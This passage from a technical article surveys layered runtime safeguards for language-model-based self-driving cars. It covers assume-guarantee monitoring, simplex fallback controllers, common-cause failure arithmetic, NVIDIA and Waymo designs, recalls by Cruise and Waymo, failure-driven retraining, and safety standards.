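Xiao and colleagues monitor both the assumption and the guarantee while a system is running, although their agents use software tools rather than drive. Their monitor attributes a failure to the surroundings if the assumption has failed permanently, and to the agent if the guarantee has failed while the assumption still holds. After a crash, this distinction would help investigators decide whether to repair the perception software or the checker.

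If the contract's assumption is that the camera view is always clear, one second of glare makes it permanently false, and the monitor would no longer report a violation if the car ran a red light ten minutes later. The guarantee should instead contain the condition, as in "whenever the view is clear, the car stops at red lights". A second rule should specify what the car does when the view isn't clear, because without it, a car that keeps driving when it can't see would still satisfy the contract.

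Some assumptions, such as those about image brightness, are easy to monitor, but the assumption that the software reports every cyclist is not, because a cyclist whom every sensor misses triggers no alarm. Monitoring therefore addresses only part of the objection.

Engineers can at least estimate how often the assumption fails. If the proof is correct, then

P(guarantee fails) ≤ P(assumption fails)

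If perception meets the proof's assumption on 95% of drives, the proof alone can guarantee safety only on those drives. Better perception would raise that percentage, but a more elaborate proof would not.

*ScenicProver* (2025) is a framework that calculates the probability that a contract holds. It counts a contract as satisfied whenever the contract's assumption is false. If the assumption holds on only 10% of drives, and the guarantee fails on half of those, the contract is still satisfied on 95% of drives. Engineers should therefore report how often the assumption holds and, separately, how often the guarantee holds when the assumption does.

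### What proof offers for each residual failure

Formal proof helps most with ego decision errors that involve distance and speed. In the earlier example, the car follows another at 15 metres and 72 km/h. No traffic rule in the GuardAD study covers this case, but a checker that requires a fail-safe plan would reject the gap because the front car might brake hard.

| Residual failure | What engineers can prove | What remains unproved |
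|---|---|---|
| Ego decision error | The trajectory avoids every modelled movement of known road users, and the car can still stop afterwards | Whether the manoeuvre is sensible, such as an unnecessary turn |
| Predicate grounding error | The rules lead to a cautious action when a predicate is "unknown" | Whether the software will notice that it has missed a cyclist |
| Instruction ambiguity | The planned path stays within one branch of a fork and passes the required checkpoints | Which branch the passenger meant |
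| Action parsing mismatch | Every action on a fixed list has exactly one translation, and the checker and controller receive the same trajectory | Whether the action the model picked from the list matches its written reasoning |

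## Combining layers so that one mistake does not pass them all

No single safeguard covers all four residual failures. For example, a proof about stopping distances can't determine which branch of a fork the passenger meant, and an extra sensor can't fix a faulty parser. Engineers therefore have to combine several safeguards and place each one where it can detect a particular kind of error. The time limits in this table are rough values for a car at 50 km/h.

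| Layer | What it sees | How fast it must act | What it can catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction check | The passenger's words, the route and the map | 10 seconds or more before the turn | Instruction ambiguity |
| Scene check | Data from several sensors, and the predicates | Within 0.1 seconds of each image | Predicate grounding errors |
| Decision check | The proposed manoeuvre and the predicates | 1 to 2 seconds, early enough for the agent to choose again | Rule violations and some ego decision errors |
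| Trajectory check | The positions and speeds the controller will follow | Under 0.1 seconds | Action parsing mismatches, and ego decision errors about distance or speed |
| Independent braking | Radar or laser distances and the car's own speed | A few hundredths of a second | Any of the four types, if it leads to an obstacle directly ahead |
| Fallback to a safe state | Free space, the car's condition and a stored plan | Starts at once and takes several seconds | Cases where every proposal fails or a layer stops working |
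| Remote help | Video and a question from the car | Seconds to minutes | Instruction ambiguity and blocked roads |
| Return to training | Recorded interventions and crashes | Days to weeks | Errors of any type that keep recurring |

Most mistakes can be caught by only a few of the eight layers. Suppose low sun hides the cyclist at the junction from the camera. The instruction, decision and trajectory checks then find nothing wrong, so the fallback never starts and the car never calls for remote help. Only the scene check and the independent braking can still prevent the collision, and only if they use a sensor other than that camera.

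The braking layer reacts quickly, so it can wait longer before braking. If the car travels at 50 km/h and the cyclist at 18 km/h, the gap shrinks by 8.9 metres a second. With a delay of 0.1 seconds and hard braking at 8 m/s², the car needs a gap of about six metres to slow to the cyclist's speed. Waiting for one decision from DriveLM with GuardAD would use up 16 metres before the car began to brake. This layer should therefore contain no language model and should not need one to authorise braking.

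Remote help, at the other extreme, is too slow for a moving car. At 50 km/h, a car travels 139 metres in the ten seconds a person may need to understand the video. The car therefore has to reach a safe state before it requests help.

The checks also have to continue after they approve an action, because the scene can change while the car carries it out. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) tested this with simulated robots, not cars. Filters that only checked actions beforehand detected none of the violations that developed during execution, while continuous monitoring detected 61.3%. Monitoring also cut the share of cases in which the robot carried on unsafely from 100% to 22.2%.

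### A simple controller behind a complex one

Yang and colleagues reviewed the usual ways of putting a vision-language model into a driving system and found that none has a safety guarantee built into its structure. A long-established way to add such a guarantee is the simplex architecture, in which a simple, trusted controller can take over from a complex one.

*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) explains the idea with a program that sorts a list. Suppose a programmer has a fast sorting program that is too complex to verify, and a slow one that is proven correct. The fast program runs first, inside a wrapper that lets it reorder the items but not change, add or delete any. A quick check then tests whether the list is in order. If it isn't, or if the fast program takes too long, the slow program sorts the list instead, so the result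 is always correct even if the fast program is faulty.

Driving is harder because no quick check can establish that a manoeuvre is the right one. Sha's solution is to check only whether the simple controller could keep the system stable after a command. The monitor rejects the command if the controller might be unable to do so, and otherwise accepts it.

In a car, the language-model agent would be the complex controller, and the simple one might do nothing but brake in its lane. A monitor decides which of them drives. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) points out that engineers have to design this switching rule separately for each system. For a stationary obstacle, it could require a gap of at least

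d = v·T + v·ρ + v² / (2b)

- v is the car's speed.
- T is the time until the monitor checks again.
- ρ is the delay before the simple controller brakes.
- b is how hard it brakes.

At 50 km/h, with a response time ρ of 0.2 s and braking deceleration b of 4 m/s², a monitor that checks every 0.1 seconds needs a gap of 28 metres. One that checks only once per agent decision, every 1.77 seconds, needs 51 metres. Checking more often therefore makes the car both safer and less cautious, because the monitor can leave the agent in control for another 23 metres.

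Sha gives the Boeing 777 as an example. Its normal flight controller is new and sophisticated, and its secondary controller is based on the control laws of the older 747. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the conditions that the secondary one can handle.

According to Sha, engineers have to verify that faults in the complex part of such a system cannot corrupt the simple part, that the simple part runs on time, and that it works correctly despite the faults the design allows for. If a car's braking software shares an overloaded processor with the language model, the braking software could run late even if both programs are correct.

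The guarantee also depends on the car responding as its designers expected. Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha, in *RSimplex*, warn that simplex may not work when a physical failure changes how the system behaves. If a slippery road cuts the car's braking from 4 to 2 m/s², its braking distance from 50 km/h doubles from 24 to 48 metres, and a monitor still set for 4 m/s² will switch to the backup too late. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes two schools of thought on how much to verify. One requires strong evidence that the monitor and the backup work, while the other makes no assumptions about the backup. For a car in traffic the stricter view seems right, because an unreliable backup can turn a false alarm into a crash.

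A single backup that only brakes will often leave the car in a bad place. *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (2023) therefore adds two backups to the main controller. One tries to reach a goal, such as a stopping place on the hard shoulder, and the other only avoids collisions. Each must take over slightly early, while the conditions it needs still hold.

Switching between controllers can be dangerous if the steering or braking changes abruptly. *Dynamic-Weighted Simplex Strategy for Learning Enabled Cyber Physical Systems* (2019) proposes using a weighted mix of the two controllers' outputs instead. Mixing suits speed better than steering, because if one controller steers left around an obstacle and the other steers right, an equal mix sends the car straight into it.

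### How shared causes undo the arithmetic

Suppose two layers each miss 1% of hazards. If their misses are independent, both layers miss 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.01%, of hazards. But suppose a tenth of each layer's misses have a shared cause, such as glare, that defeats both. Both layers then miss 0.1% of hazards for that reason. Each also misses another 0.9% of hazards independently, and these misses coincide for about 0.008% of hazards. Together the layers miss about 0.11% of hazards, roughly eleven times as many as if all their misses were independent.

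For n layers that each miss a fraction p, with a fraction β of those misses shared by all of them, the joint miss rate is approximately

P(all miss) = β·p + ((1 − β)·p)ⁿ

| Share of misses with a common cause | Two layers miss | Three layers miss |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.01% | 0.0001% |
| 1% | 0.02% | 0.01% |
| 10% | 0.11% | 0.10% |
| 50% | 0.50% | 0.50% |

If the layers share a tenth of their misses, a third layer adds almost no protection. Halving both layers' miss rates would lower the joint rate from 0.11% to about 0.05%, but reducing the fraction of shared misses from 10% to 1% would lower it to 0.02%. Engineers with a limited budget may therefore gain more from making the layers different than from improving each one.

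The formula applies only to layers that could catch the same hazard. An instruction check misses every hidden cyclist, so multiplying by its error rate would be meaningless.

A shared camera is the most obvious common cause of failure across layers, and a shared model family is a less visible one. In SafeAuto, GPT-4o helped write the traffic rules and also translates the agent's answers into predicates, so a misunderstanding of "yield" could enter both the rule and the action it is supposed to check. Using another company's model might not remove the problem, because both models may have learned from much the same text. A shared rule author causes a similar problem, because an engineer who never thinks of a towed vehicle will leave it out of both the decision check and the trajectory check, and probably out of the tests as well.

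Measuring β requires testing many hazards. If two layers jointly miss 0.1% of hazards, a test with 10,000 different hazards would produce only about ten joint misses. Researchers can learn more per test by introducing one problem, such as glare, a wrong map or a misleading instruction, and counting how many layers fail.

### What NVIDIA and Waymo have built

NVIDIA's driving platform, DRIVE AV, runs two stacks (complete sets of driving software) side by side. One is an end-to-end AI stack, and the other is a safety-certified stack that uses conventional methods for perception and planning. NVIDIA says that in the Mercedes-Benz CLA, the AI stack does the core driving and the conventional stack adds redundancy and guardrails. The car's system is Level 2, so the human driver must still supervise it and is effectively another layer.

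Sources differ on whether NVIDIA's Alpamayo, a language model, runs in the car itself. NVIDIA's product page says that Alpamayo is deployed on the AI stack. Converge Digest's *NVIDIA Aligns Open Reasoning Models and DRIVE Hyperion* describes it as a large "teacher" that developers distil into smaller production models and don't run directly in vehicles. Both can be true if the deployed version is a distilled one. In that case, a model derived from a language model is part of the system that drives the car, but results for the full Alpamayo may not apply to it.

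Two stacks could protect well against failures that share a cause, especially since NVIDIA describes redundancy in sensing, planning and execution. But on its product page, NVIDIA doesn't explain how the car chooses when the stacks disagree or give figures on how often they fail together.

Waymo's robotaxis have no driver to supervise them. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes a separate onboard layer that checks every proposed trajectory against physical limits and traffic laws. A vision-language model trained with Gemini contributes only "hints" about unusual scenes, because Waymo found such models too slow for real-time control and too weak at spatial reasoning. For example, the model can prompt the car to turn around when a vehicle ahead is on fire, even if the lane beside it is clear. Srikanth Thirumalai, who leads Waymo's onboard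 software, explained this caution in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) by saying that even the best models still hallucinate.

Waymo's validation layer may fail for the same reasons as the system it checks, although Waymo calls it independent. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes one encoder that combines the camera, laser and radar data, and one decoder that produces both the car's trajectories and the signals for validating them. Even if the sensors fail for different reasons, an error in that encoder could affect both the plan and its check. The same foundation model also underlies the simulator that tests the driver and the "Critic" that searches the logs for bad driving. A rare scene that the model misinterprets could therefore get past the validation layer, the simulator and the Critic.

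Waymo reports more than 200 million driverless miles and, in the 2025 article, over ten times fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers have. These figures support the safety of the system as a whole. Neither article reports how many unsafe trajectories the validation layer stops or lets through, so we can't tell from this record how much of the safety comes from that layer.

### When deployed safeguards failed

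Official recalls show how a safety layer can itself cause harm on public roads. In October 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco knocked a pedestrian into the path of a robotaxi from Cruise, then a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about six metres. Cruise's recall report to NHTSA, which covered 950 cars, explained that the software had classified the crash as a side impact. Pulling over was the fallback meant to make the car safe, but it caused further injury because that layer made a predicate grounding error and acted on a false description of the scene.

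Two months later, a Waymo car in Phoenix hit a pickup truck that was being towed backwards at an angle, and a few minutes after that a second Waymo car hit the same truck. Waymo recalled the software in 444 cars because it had mispredicted how the towed truck would move. Cars with the same software do not fail independently, so a fleet can repeat one mistake until somebody notices the pattern.

In December 2025, Waymo recalled the software in about 3,000 cars that could drive past stopped school buses with their red lights flashing. Stopping for these buses is an explicit traffic rule, the kind that a rule check should handle best. Following the rule still depends on perception to recognise the bus and its lights, and on the planner to keep the car stopped.

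None of these cases is good evidence about language-model drivers. Cruise blamed its system's classification of the crash, and Waymo blamed its system's prediction of the truck's motion. Neither explanation involved a language model. Waymo's vision-language model might have contributed a signal near a school bus, but the public accounts don't show that it did.

### Returning failures to training

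*CorrectAD* (Ma, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) automatically uses recorded failures to improve neural planners that contain no language model. GPT-4o examines a collision and attributes it to the foreground, the background or the weather. It then describes what new training data should contain and finds similar road layouts in the existing data. A video generator produces new scenes from these layouts, and the planner trains on the old and new data together.

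After three rounds, UniAD's average collision rate on recorded nuScenes scenes fell from 0.31% to 0.19%. Targeting the failures and generating new scenes both mattered, since the rate was 0.31% with generated scenes that did not target the failures and 0.29% with targeted data but no generator. For another planner, VAD, the rate fell only from 0.22% to 0.20%.

Two of the headline figures from Ma and colleagues need correcting. They report that the method corrected 62.5% of UniAD's failures, but failures fell from 22 to 14, a reduction of 36%. The 62.5% figure happens to equal the share of the previous round's failures that remained unresolved (10 of 16). They also claim a 27% lower collision rate on a private dataset, but their table for that dataset lists no collision rates. The 27% reduction was in distance from the recorded trajectory.

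Four of the 14 remaining failures were new, so retraining fixed some failures but caused others. Each update therefore needs to be tested on all the old failures and on scenes not used in training.

CorrectAD counts only collisions as failures, which Ma and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation. It would ignore a car that followed too closely without crashing, took the wrong branch, or avoided a crash after a parsing mismatch only because another layer braked. Waymo's Critic is a better source of lessons because it flags poor driving as well as crashes. A layered car should record every intervention and its probable type. Otherwise, the errors that the agent most needs to unlearn will go unnoticed because the most successful layers corrected them.

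### What extra layers cost

Each added check can increase the number of safe actions rejected. The seven runtime checks that Or lists range from the validity of the scene data to the availability of a fallback, and an action would be authorised only if it passed them all. If each check independently rejected 1% of safe actions, together they would reject 6.8%. For DriveLM with GuardAD, that would be about 140 unnecessary rejections an hour.

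*Causal Scene Narration* shows that a badly tuned layer can make an agent drive worse. In its CARLA tests, a monitor made a version of the LMDrive agent brake hard whenever the time to collision fell below two seconds. The driving score dropped from 32.49 to 22.02 out of 100, mainly because the car kept stopping until routes timed out. The infraction score also got worse.

Layers can interfere with each other even when none of their checks is triggered. When the agent received better descriptions of the hazards around it, its driving score rose to 40.45. Adding a different monitor, which checked for wrong directions and for a stuck car, reduced the score to 35.74, although neither check was triggered in 96 logged runs. This was probably because the monitor's software capped steering at 80% of its maximum, which limited the sharper turns that the better-informed agent made around hazards.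 The explanation is plausible but unproven, because the 95% intervals for the two scores overlap slightly and nobody repeated the test without the cap.

Braking and recovery could conflict similarly. If the car swerves around a lorry and the emergency brake reacts to the lorry halfway through, the car may stop across two lanes. One component should have final control over steering and braking, and engineers should test the combined command as well as each layer's request.

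Delay depends mostly on how many language models the car has to wait for, since formal trajectory checks like SanDRA's are fast. Slow checks can still help if they run in parallel and the fast layers never wait for them.

The number of combinations to test grows faster than the number of layers. Seven runtime layers that can each be on or off give 128 combinations, and running each combination once on Fail2Drive's 200 routes would take 25,600 runs. Testing all 21 pairs is more practical, but would miss failures that occur only when three or more layers interact.

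### What safety standards require

ISO 21448, an international standard, covers hazards that arise when nothing is broken, such as when a detector works as designed but misses a cyclist in glare. It classifies scenarios as known or unknown, and as hazardous or harmless. Developers must show that the risk from known hazardous scenarios is acceptable, and provide evidence that the risk from unknown ones is low enough. They set their own acceptance criteria and must justify them.

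UL 4600, a US standard for autonomous products, requires a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a particular use. It also requires developers to monitor indicators after deployment that would reveal a false assumption. It doesn't set a maximum crash rate or prescribe an architecture. A credible safety case for a car with layered safeguards would have to defend the claim that the layers fail independently, not just list them. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (2026) develops reusable safety-case arguments from the SimLingo model.

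UN Regulation No. 157 is more specific, but covers only automated lane keeping. The system must avoid collisions that a competent and careful human driver could avoid, and must bring the car to a safe state if the driver doesn't take over when asked. Authorities audit the manufacturer's safety process and test the car on tracks and public roads. UN working groups have also prepared a broader regulation for automated driving, which combines a safety case with audits, tests and monitoring in service.

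These rules apply whether or not the car contains a language model, and a benchmark score is not sufficient evidence under any of them. Relying on road mileage alone is slow because, by the 3/n rule, showing that an event occurs less than once in 100 million miles takes about 300 million miles without that event. If developers replace the language model halfway through, they have to justify counting the earlier miles.
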